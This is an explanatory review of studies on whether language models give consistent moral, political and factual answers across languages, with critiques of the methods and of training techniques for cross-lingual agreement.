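A model can give the same verdicts in every language and fail to match a community's verdicts, or change its verdicts between languages and still match them. Suppose English and Hindi speakers judge 100 dilemmas and their majorities differ on 20. The table describes three invented models that all match the English majority on all 100 dilemmas when asked in English.

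| Invented model | Matches the Hindi majority | Same verdict in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the English majority's verdict in both languages | 80% | 100% |
| Gives each community's own verdict | 100% | 80% |
| Gives the wrong verdict at random on a fifth of the Hindi dilemmas | 80% | 68% |

The first and third models have identical scores, but the first gives the same verdicts in every language and the third is unreliable in Hindi. The second has the best scores, and its verdicts differ between languages on exactly the dilemmas where the communities differ. To tell whether a changed verdict is an error, a researcher must know how often the communities disagree, which Farid and colleagues don't report. On contested matters such as political positions, a community may have no clear majority for a model to match.

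To measure agreement, the team pooled all the models and counted how often a model gave different verdicts on the same dilemma in two languages. On the English-origin datasets, English verdicts differed from Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from Russian in 20% and from Chinese in 21%. On CMoralEval, Chinese and English disagreed least often, in 18% of cases. On UniMoral, English, Spanish and Russian differed from one another in only 9% to 13% of cases.

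CMoralEval shows that models can agree across languages without being accurate. Their average score against its Chinese labels was 0.46 in Chinese and no higher than 0.52 in any language, about what guessing would give. But the models gave the same verdict in Chinese and English on 82% of the items. A simple bias, such as calling most actions permissible, would produce both figures, so agreement between languages is weak evidence of a considered judgment.

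On UniMoral, the English and Russian verdicts differed on at most 13% of the dilemmas, but the average F1 scores were 18 points apart. If both languages had the same answer key, changing 13% of the verdicts could change accuracy by at most 13 points, and F1 is usually close to accuracy. The rest of the gap probably comes from answer keys that differ between the two communities, or from unreadable replies that lowered the scores but were left out of the verdict comparison.

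A more basic problem with the UniMoral comparison is that Farid and colleagues describe its dilemmas as collected independently in each language but compare the verdicts as if the dilemmas were the same. If the dilemmas are unrelated, a disagreement rate of 9% to 13% would require the models to choose the same option more than 90% of the time. If they are versions of the same dilemmas, somebody must have translated them, so UniMoral is not free of translation after all.

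The 18% to 21% on the other datasets also needs a baseline. Some of it would remain if the researchers gave a model the same dilemma twice in English, because its responses vary between runs, or gave it two English wordings of the dilemma. Bandarkar and colleagues found that rewording an English question changed Qwen's factual answers almost as often as translating it did.

Some of the disagreement might still come from the model adapting to the values of the people whose language it is using. To test this, the team used the answers that UniMoral's annotators gave to a questionnaire about moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty, and checked which values predicted the models' choices. Care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 dilemmas per language, the test could have missed a modest link, but the result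 does not support adaptation.

### What the translation checks can rule out

A moral verdict can depend on a single word, so translation errors are an obvious possible cause of the differences between languages. The team had native speakers compare translations of a sample of the dilemmas by SeamlessM4T, Google Translate and several Llama models. The speakers judged SeamlessM4T's translation closest in meaning for most of the sample. The comparison doesn't measure how often SeamlessM4T's translations were wrong.

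As a second check, the team plotted sentence embeddings for ten dilemmas from each of three groups: those that every model got right in all languages, those that every model got wrong in all languages, and those that the models got right only in the source language. In all three groups, the six language versions of a dilemma lay close together and away from the other dilemmas.

That rules out gross failures, such as a translation about something else. But a missing "not" or a softened insult would probably move a point very little on such a plot, and could easily reverse the verdict. A better test would measure whether translations in the third group lie further from their originals than translations in the first, but ten dilemmas per group are too few for that.

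*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates the language of the dilemma from the language the model reasons in, which Farid and colleagues changed together. Li, Kang and De Bie ran their experiment on dilemmas translated by a language model, then repeated it for eight models with Google Translate and got nearly the same result. Their study covers only English and Chinese.

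### Changing only the language of the rationale

When a model reads a dilemma in Chinese and reasons in Chinese, either step could change its verdict. Li and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. They used 847 stories from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from CMoralEval, rewritten in the same first-person style. The model judged whether the narrator of each story had acted wrongly.

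The instructions set the language of the rationale by describing the model as a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks only in that language. Nine reasoning models completed all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of Reddit authors that Baidu's Ernie 4.5, one of the nine, judged to be in the wrong.

| | English rationale | Chinese rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **English dilemma** | 54.9 | 33.7 |
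| **Chinese dilemma** | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Switching Ernie's rationale from English to Chinese lowered the figure by 21.2 points for English dilemmas and 26.5 points for Chinese ones, an average of about 24 points. Translating the dilemma changed the figure by less than 3 points. Li and colleagues calculated both shifts for each model, ignoring direction, and averaged them over the nine models. Changing the language of the rationale produced an average shift of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.9 on the Chinese stories. Changing the language of the dilemma produced average shifts of 3.5 and 3.3 points.

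This is what they mean when they report that the language of the rationale contributes about twice as much variance. The factor of two is approximate. The verdict rates they list for each model give average shifts of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones, with the larger shift in each pair coming from the language of the rationale.

These shifts measure how harsh a model is overall, not how many of its verdicts change. Counting individual verdicts gives a different picture:

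| Verdicts that changed, average of nine models | Reddit stories | Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|
| After changing the dilemma's language | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| After changing the rationale's language | 17.8% | 13.1% |

By this count, the language of the dilemma matters at least as much. The two results are compatible because a model usually became harsher on some stories and more lenient on others when the dilemma's language changed, and these changes cancel out in the overall rate. When the rationale changed from English to Chinese, however, 68% of the changed verdicts on the Reddit stories went from "acted wrongly" to "acted reasonably".

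Li and colleagues conclude that a model has much the same moral priorities in both languages but applies them more leniently in Chinese. They had five language models rate how strongly each story featured considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority, then estimated how much each consideration affected the verdicts. The order of importance hardly changed between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, while the baseline severity changed a lot. Their conclusion fits the pattern of verdicts, but the ratings come from language models, and human raters agreed with them only loosely on some considerations.

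Some models kept reasoning in Chinese about dilemmas written in Chinese, even when told to think in English. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the language of the reasoning shifted verdict rates 1.46 times as much as the language of the dilemma did.

Ernie never followed the instruction to think in English on the Chinese dataset, so it presumably reasoned in Chinese under both instructions. But it judged 43.6% of the authors to be in the wrong when told it was a native English speaker, and 31.5% when told it was a native Chinese speaker. The description of the speaker probably changed the verdicts by itself, much as Manev's persona prompts changed Gemma's answers without changing the language.

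Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. In a test of just 30 stories, this reduced the number of changed verdicts by only 12% to 33%.

### Where the verdicts diverge

A short factual answer follows almost directly from the language transition in the last layers. When the model writes a rationale before its verdict, the choice of language can affect the outcome in more ways, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. If it writes a sentence in Chinese about what a household owes its guests, every layer processes that sentence before the model reaches a verdict. Wording chosen in the last layers can therefore change what the earlier layers compute for later words.

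In one Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their home, to stop showering together. In English, the model judged her to be in the wrong, reasoning that she had imposed a needless restriction on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it judged that she was not, reasoning that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the story indicates that the family is Chinese. The language of both the dilemma and the rationale had changed, so the assumption could have come from either change.

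The experiment can't show which layers are responsible, and Li and colleagues claim only that the language of the written rationale affects the verdict. The rationale's length may also contribute. The Chinese rationales had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the shorter rationales may also leave out considerations that count against the author.

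The models also judged each story only once per condition, at temperature zero, so the study does not measure how many verdicts would change after a minor rewording in the same language. This affects the counts of changed verdicts more than the consistent shift towards leniency, since random changes would mostly cancel out.

A shared internal mechanism doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in every language either. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reports that the internal basis for refusing harmful requests is partly shared across languages, but how readily a model refuses varies greatly by language.

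### Similar reasons and different verdicts

Farid and colleagues found that the rationales, unlike the verdicts, were much alike across languages. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate how strongly each of ten ethical theories influenced the rationales of Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. *Utilitarianism*, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, led in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, however, *deontology*, which judges actions by duties and rules, led with 38%.

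Part of this similarity comes from the prompts. The ETHICS prompts often specify which theory to apply. One asks for the action with the best overall well-being, another explains that deontology is about duties and rules, and a third asks for a judgment according to virtue ethics. Since the models received the same instructions in every language, their rationales would tend to mention the same theories even if the models would reason quite differently without those instructions.

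Using a model as annotator adds another uncertainty. One expert checked its ratings on 40 rationales, half in English and half in Hindi. The expert and the model agreed well on which steps each rationale contained, such as identifying the people affected or weighing consequences (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 in English and 0.68 in Hindi). Their ratings for the theories differed by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi.

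Those differences look small because each rationale has ten ratings, and most theories play little part in any one rationale. If the ten ratings add up to 1, as the reported shares suggest, two raters who named entirely different theories would differ by an average of only 0.2 per rating. On that scale, 0.14 is poor agreement, and it occurs in the one language with a different leading theory. The expert did not check the other four languages.

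Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages that appear word for word in its rationales. Only about 3% of the text in the English rationales matched, and the matching web pages were mostly in the same language as the rationale. They infer that the model forms similar moral ideas from different sources. But a search for identical wording will find mostly pages in the same language, so it can't show whether the model learned a principle from English text and expressed it in Hindi.

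Even perfect ratings would not show that judgments are shared across languages, because one moral theory can support opposite verdicts. In a classic dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. A utilitarian could argue that he should, because a life outweighs the inventor's loss, or that he shouldn't, because theft discourages people from developing drugs. An annotator would label both arguments utilitarian. The shares are also calculated over many dilemmas, so two languages could have equal shares of utilitarian rationales even if those rationales were for different dilemmas.

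The Heinz dilemma is part of the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to separate verdicts from reasons. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave the test to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 in six languages. The model gives a verdict on each dilemma, then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. It scores higher for choosing considerations that a theory of moral development assigns to its later stages. Scores were high in both English and Russian, but the verdicts of GPT-4 and Llama 2 differed most between these two languages. The test had only nine dilemmas, but it showed early on that good reasoning scores in two languages don't imply the same verdicts.

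In an example from Farid and colleagues, a model gave similar reasons in two languages but reached opposite verdicts. Someone had given up exercise sessions because the trainer had overworked herself and was taking a break, and the model had to say whether this was a valid excuse. It accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. Yet the Russian rationale had more in common with the Arabic one than with the English one. The Russian and Arabic rationales both treated the break as a sign that the trainer was no longer effective, while the English one called her overwork a fair and relevant reason.

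For each Reddit story, Li and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar a model's English and Chinese rationales were. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of the 13,017 pairs, and still differed in 14.5% of the quarter of pairs with the most similar rationales.

The rate fell to 2.9% (32 of 1,092 pairs) only when the short explanations accompanying the verdicts were also among the most similar. That drop is partly a matter of definition, since an explanation usually makes clear which verdict it supports. Similar explanations alone were a much weaker sign of the same verdict. Like the cosine similarity of hidden states, the similarity of two explanations partly reflects their common subject, so any two explanations about the same shower will have much in common whichever verdicts they support.

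## Political questions in fourteen languages

Political questions rarely have reference answers like those UniMoral's annotators supplied for moral dilemmas. Researchers usually give models a questionnaire instead and compare the resulting positions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages.

### 300 versions of one questionnaire

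The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers determine a position between −10 and +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The scoring formula is secret, so the team submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked out the weights from the results. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis and one affects neither.

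The models were four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 4 to 32 billion. The researchers calculated each model's expected coordinates from the probabilities it gave to the four answer keys, such as A to D, without having it write any text. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the result still depends on how the test is worded and laid out, so each model took the test in 300 versions per condition, which varied the language, instructions, answer keys and order of the options. Each language appeared in about 21 of the 300 versions.

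Reversing the options and the keys cancels out a preference for a particular letter or position. Otherwise, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis despite having no political view.

The team tested each model without a persona, as a centrist, and as a persona from each of the map's four corners, such as a Marxist. Some persona prompts were short labels, and others described the persona's principles in several sentences.

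### Small shifts between languages and large ones between personas

When given no persona, the larger models were mostly on the libertarian left. Gemma 3 1B was near the centre, but only because its answers didn't lean consistently in any direction.

Changing the language often moved a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, while giving it a persona moved it much further. On the economic axis, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The personas therefore usually kept their order in every language. French and German moved positions about as much as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian, which have little training text.

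Debevc and colleagues think the models probably apply one broadly shared ideological representation in all 14 languages, while translations and language-specific word probabilities shift the output. They infer this from the models' answers and did not examine hidden states.

The shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points understate how far apart some languages are, because they are a kind of standard deviation across languages. If the 14 positions roughly follow a bell curve, the two languages furthest apart would typically differ by about 1.7 to 2.7 points. That is too little to make a Marxist persona and a free-marketeer persona trade places, but it is close to Gemma 3 12B's distance from the economic centre without a persona.

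### Other ways to get the same pattern

The stable order of the personas is weak evidence for a shared ideology, because the prompt supplied the ideology. A model that had learned what Marxists believe separately from French and Slovenian texts would also put the Marxist on the left in both languages. The positions the model takes without a persona are better evidence about the model itself, and language has a proportionally larger effect on them.

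A model can also have similar positions in two languages while giving different answers. Moving from one extreme answer to the other on a single economic proposition changes the coordinate by 1.11 points on average, so one such reversal could account for a typical language effect. But a model could also reverse eight of the 18 economic answers, four in each direction, and end up almost where it started. Moral verdicts showed a similar pattern, as translating a dilemma changed many individual judgments but hardly changed a model's overall severity. Debevc and colleagues did analyse single propositions, but they pooled the languages. Counting how many propositions get the same answer in all 14 languages would test their interpretation more directly.

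A tendency to agree with statements could cause some of the shifts. In Park and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B accepted false statements far more readily in Korean than in English, and reversing the options does not remove such a tendency. On the social axis, agreement counts in one direction for 31 propositions and in the other for 12, so a model that tends to agree in a given language would shift its position in that language. On the economic axis, the split is nine and nine, and the effect should mostly cancel out. Because Debevc and colleagues found that language mattered most on the economic axis, a tendency to agree is probably not the main cause.

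They also name translation as a possible cause and note that they varied the language but not the country. A French questionnaire could come from Paris or Dakar, and the model received no information about which.

None of this makes a shared representation unlikely, because languages share much of their processing in the middle layers. A researcher could test for one with the method Ravisankar and colleagues used for reading questions. This would mean copying the hidden state from a French run into a Slovenian run of the same proposition, then comparing the effect with that of copying from a run with the same answer letter but a different proposition.

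### How much answers vary within one language

A difference between a model's answers in two languages means little until we know how much its answers vary within one language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times each at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little randomness. The answers hardly varied on mathematics problems, but on the subjective task of choosing an emoji to fit a tweet, the five answers were not all the same for more than half of the questions.

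A model can have a fairly strong favourite answer and still answer inconsistently. If it gives its favourite 87% of the time, five answers to the same question will all match only about half the time. Two answers in the same language would differ about 23% of the time, which is more often than moral verdicts differed between English and Spanish, Russian or Chinese in Farid and colleagues' study. However, political answers may be more or less stable than choices of emoji.

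Zhang and colleagues also gave 106 models 150,000 value questions each and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people. Individual answers fluctuated, but each model's answers clustered around a fairly stable average. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of people within any single country. A comparison of languages that uses only one answer from each will therefore mostly pick up the fluctuation in individual answers.

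When Debevc and colleagues recalculated their results for lower temperatures, the total variation in the larger models' answers stayed roughly the same. The answers became less random but depended more on how the prompt was worded. Taking the most common of ten answers, as in the ensembling test, would therefore not remove the variation caused by wording unless the ten prompts were worded differently.

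Letting a model reason before it answers can change its political position more than switching languages does. In English, the Qwen 3 models on average scored further left and more libertarian when they reasoned first than when they only chose an option. The average difference was 1.91 points on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, though only 12 prompts per model were directly comparable.

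Models' answers also depend on the kind of text they are writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The models either chose directly or made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each comparison ran 20 times. Switching from one of these settings to another changed the choices significantly in 37% of the 300 combinations of model, question and pair of settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting. Paraphrasing and changes in temperature had much smaller effects.

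Trhlik and colleagues also describe earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, in which models' preferences stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages. Preferences are coherent if they fit together, for example if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A model could be coherent in each language and still rank the same things differently between languages.

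### Disputed territories in the claimants' languages

There is no particular reason for French and Slovenian texts to disagree on most of the compass propositions, but the two sides of a territorial dispute often write in different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a dataset built from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. It covers 251 territories with 726 questions in 49 languages. The questions ask which claimant a territory belongs to, in the languages of all its claimants and in English.

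For the 161 territories that one country controls, they compared how often a model named that country when asked in its own language and when asked in the other claimants' languages. The table shows the results for GPT-4, in percent. Agreement is the share of language pairs in which GPT-4 named the same country, and covers all 251 territories.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Names the controller, in the controller's language | Names the controller, in other claimants' languages | Agreement between languages |
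|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9 | 63.2 | 70.8 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Answer as a citizen of a claimant country | 80.6 | 60.3 | 63.7 |

GPT-4 was 13.7 percentage points less likely to name the controlling country when the question was in a rival's language. That fits a bias towards the country whose language is used. But GPT-4 named the controller 79.5% of the time in English, so the controller's own language gave no advantage over English. Weaker command of some of the other languages could explain part of the drop. The citizen persona's effect is clearer because the persona widened the gap without changing the language of any question.

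GPT-4's answer about Crimea changed with the language of the question. Asked in Russian, it said that the peninsula belongs to Russia, but added that most countries recognise it as Ukrainian. Asked in Ukrainian, it said that Crimea belongs to Ukraine and called the annexation illegal. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and most countries regard it as part of Ukraine, so the two answers may reflect different readings of "belongs to" as well as different national biases. For Taiwan and the Golan Heights, GPT-4 gave the same answer to the plain question in both languages tested. Adding the peacekeeper persona made the answers differ in both cases, but made them agree on Crimea.

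Li, Haider and Callison-Burch recorded one answer per question at temperature zero, so they had no measure of how much answers vary within a language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) has a better design for this. It uses three prompts in Turkish and three in Greek about the Aegean islands, so the effects of wording and language can be compared.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

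Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. Each model rated its agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, rating each statement ten times in each of 112 languages. In one pair, the first statement bases Russia's claim to Crimea on historical ties, and the second bases Ukraine's claim on internationally recognised borders.

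The *balance* is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, so the models leaned towards Ukraine throughout, but by different amounts:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

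The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is too large to be sampling noise. Each language has 600 ratings, and even if they were as scattered as the scale allows, the standard error of the gap would be less than 6 points. Translation is a more serious concern because Chupilkin used only automatic checks on the translations.

He also assigned each country the average balance of its official languages. Countries with a more pro-Ukrainian balance gave Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 among 41 donors) and were less favourable towards Russia in opinion surveys. The pattern held in all three models.

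The results for low-resource languages on this map need careful interpretation. A model that understood nothing would agree equally with both sides and score 0, which would look more pro-Russian on this scale than any actual result. Sango has the weakest lean towards Ukraine, but it also has very little text online, so its score could be a weakened version of the same opinion rather than a more pro-Russian one. This would resemble the unbiased errors described by Piratla and colleagues. Poor comprehension cannot explain the Russian and Mandarin figures, because both languages have plenty of training text.

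### Different answers learned from different texts

When Llama 2 answered "Toronto" in Chinese, the right answer had appeared in its middle layers, but the last layers lost it. A question about Crimea may involve no such loss. If Russian and Ukrainian texts give different answers, a model that has learned both well will tend to answer differently in each language. Making its Russian answer match its English one would then replace one learned view with another rather than recover a lost answer.

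The best evidence that training text can cause this comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but in between about 3% and 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions.

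They then trained Llama 2 13B further on government-scripted news articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its Chinese answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic country. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the change doesn't come merely from training on more Chinese text.

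The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and less to Korean. English answers also changed. This uneven spread resembles that of single facts, which transfer more easily between languages that share a script. Waight and colleagues did not examine the model's layers, so the experiment does not show whether the new view is stored in the middle layers that languages share or in parts specific to Chinese.

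Commercial models show the same difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time, so the Chinese answers were not simply more positive about everything. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, models' local-language answers were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* presents the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons are correlations, and no one outside the companies knows what text the models were trained on.

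Not every study finds a large effect of language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that changing the prompt language seldom changed four models' stated opinion of a country. This is consistent with Chupilkin's results, in which the strength of the lean varied by 43 points but the favoured side never changed. The model's origin may matter more than the language of the question. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), which covers East Asian disputes, distinguishes between bias due to a model's main training language and bias triggered by the language of the question. The two are hard to tell apart in a model such as YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English.

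A model that has learned different answers in different languages may still have more than one available in each. GPT-4's answers about the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, changed when the prompt asked it to consider the population's language and religion first. In Hebrew, it described the population as mainly Jewish and Hebrew-speaking and chose Israel. In Arabic, it described the population as Muslim and Arabic-speaking and chose Syria. About half the residents are Israelis and half are Arabs, most of them Druze, so GPT-4 based each answer on the half that supported it.

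## Training a model to agree with itself, and what its agreement then shows

Developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language. Several teams have done this for factual questions, where an answer key shows whether the newly consistent answers are correct. Their results also matter for moral and political questions because they show how much more consistent a model can get without becoming more accurate.

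### PolyFact

Von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact from Wikidata. It contains 58,807 facts, each written as a four-option question in 12 languages. The facts cover 14 relations, such as a book's author or a person's place of death. The team reserved 2,039 facts for testing.

An early version of the dataset had a flaw that could mislead any study of agreement. A simple program that ignored the question and picked the option that was most often a correct answer elsewhere in the dataset scored 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that did the same would choose the same option in all 12 languages and look consistent without recalling anything. The team redrew the wrong options from the pool of correct answers, in the same proportions, and the program's score fell to 29%.

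Before any further training, Qwen 2.5 7B got 5.3% of the test facts right in all 12 languages, while OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on less multilingual text, got 1.7%.

### Four training methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately, and nothing in it rewards agreement.

*Direct consistency optimization* (DCO) needs no correct answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. Suppose the model gives an answer *y* the probability p(*y*) in English and gives its translation the probability q(*y*) in Swahili. Training moves the two sets of probabilities towards these targets:

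English: proportional to p(*y*) · q(*y*)^β₁

Swahili: proportional to q(*y*) · p(*y*)^β₂

The strengths β₁ and β₂ control how far each language follows the other. When both are 1, the two languages have the same target. For example, if English gives London 90% and Paris 10%, and Swahili gives London 30% and Paris 70%, the products are 0.27 and 0.07. After normalization, both languages move towards 79% for London, because the model was more confident in English.

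Following the more confident language usually helps, because a model tends to spread its probability over several options when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues measured this spread in Qwen 2.5 14B as entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. Entropy averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

*CM-Align* (2025) uses as its reference the English answer that agrees best with the model's other English answers. In each of the other languages, it marks the answer most similar to that reference as preferred and the least similar as rejected, then trains the model to favour the preferred answer.

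Von Rad and colleagues' own method is a variant of *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers and trains the model to favor those that score above the group's average. The model answers each question eight times in each of the 12 languages, giving eight sets of 12 answers. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong option scores 0, and an answer that is not among the options loses half a point. A set's score is the sum of these points, plus one extra point if all 12 answers are correct, for a maximum of 13.

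GRPO normally compares answers within one language. Here the group contains the answers from all 12 languages, so a fact gives no training signal if every answer earns the same reward. Training therefore concentrates on facts whose answers earn different rewards. The reward still depends on the correct answer, so the model is not rewarded for repeating the same mistake in every language.

### Gains in consistency and in accuracy

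The table gives percentages. PolyFact accuracy is the average over the nine languages with the most resources. The KLAR column covers the seven KLAR languages used in training, and on KLAR the model has to write the answer without seeing any options.

| | PolyFact accuracy | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong | KLAR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B**, before | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 |
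| SFT | 50.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 |
| DCO | 47.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| CM-Align | 49.8 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
| GRPO, pooled languages | 49.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, before | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 |
| SFT | 61.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| DCO | 59.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, pooled languages | 59.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 |

Both models were most consistent after DCO, but OLMo 2's accuracy hardly changed. The share of facts on which OLMo 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong rose from 3.2% to 10.5%, and more than a third of the increase came from consistently wrong answers. Its English accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.9%, so some of the new agreement came from its English answers moving towards those in weaker languages.

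In Qwen 2.5, DCO raised PolyFact accuracy by 5 points but did not help the model write answers when given no options. The training evidently taught it to rank candidates similarly in each language, a narrower skill than recalling the fact. In OLMo 2, SFT raised accuracy by 4 points without making the model more consistent.

The pooled reward worked best for written answers in Qwen 2.5, and it also improved results by an average of 8.2 points in ten languages not used in training. Von Rad and colleagues take this as evidence that the models already had many of the facts and learned to retrieve them more reliably. But they report that most of OLMo 2's improvement came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers or the word "what".

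They also say that the pooled reward narrows the spread between OLMo 2's strong and weak languages. This is true of relative gains, which were 162% in Arabic and 17% in English. But in percentage points, English gained 10.9 and the other six trained languages gained 8.0 on average, so English's average lead over them widened from about 45 points to 48.

On Global-MMLU, a harder exam, the pooled reward raised OLMo 2's RankC by 3.3 points but changed average accuracy by less than a point. The share of questions the model answered correctly in every language rose by 0.2 points, and the share it got consistently wrong rose by 1.5 points. The second increase is only about six questions out of 400, but it shows how a consistency score can improve without better answers.

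### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Liu and colleagues produced a clearer case by varying the strengths β₁ and β₂ while aligning English with Swahili. RankC started at 49.4%.

| | RankC afterwards (%) | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili follows English | 56.6 | about 0 | +4.2 |

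Making a model more consistent across languages can also make it less accurate. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the hidden states of Aya Expanse 8B with a method fitted to factual questions, then gave the model a four-option exam. Cross-lingual consistency, measured by RankC, rose by 26.5 points, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing, because the model now chose the same letter for nearly every question.

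*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids rewarding this by measuring agreement in one direction. It takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculates the share that the model also judges correctly in the other language. This requires knowing the correct verdict for each claim.

Qi, Wang and colleagues tested a method that trains a model towards the answer it gives in most languages, but that answer was correct only 39% to 60% of the time. Agreement across languages is a better sign of correctness in mathematics. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, rewarded each answer according to how common it was among the model's answers in all languages. They started from 1,000 English problems, which the models translated themselves, and used no correct answers. Accuracy on a multilingual test rose by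 7.8 points in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model they trained and by 21.7 in the largest. Two faulty calculations rarely end in the same number, so an answer that recurs across languages is probably right. Wrong answers coincide much more often when there are only four options, and more often still when there are only two.

Training for consistency could also remove differences that ought to exist. For example, the usual answer to whether to tip in a restaurant differs between English and Japanese. Liu and colleagues warn about this risk, and Qi, Wang and colleagues tested for it. Training on ordinary facts caused no systematic loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers differ by country. When models wrote their own answers about everyday life, accuracy outside English sometimes fell, by 4.3 points in the worst case. These losses were small, but the models had not been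 trained to agree on cultural questions.

### Changes inside the trained models

Von Rad and colleagues used the logit lens to follow two failed conversions. In one, OLMo 2 ranked "London" high but not the Spanish "Londres". After training with the pooled reward, "Londres" rose earlier and overtook "London". The Chinese example showed the same change, but two examples are too few to tell how often this happened.

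The team then looked for language-specific neurons (neurons are the units inside an MLP). They measured how often each neuron was active in each of the 12 languages, selected the 1% with the most uneven activity, and assigned each to the language in which it was active most often. The pooled reward raised the number assigned to English from 1,671 to 2,310 and lowered the number assigned to Bengali and Swahili by about a third. The researchers link this training to "reduced language specialization", but the counts cannot show a reduction, because the method always selects 1% of the neurons, so a rise for English requires a fall for other languages.

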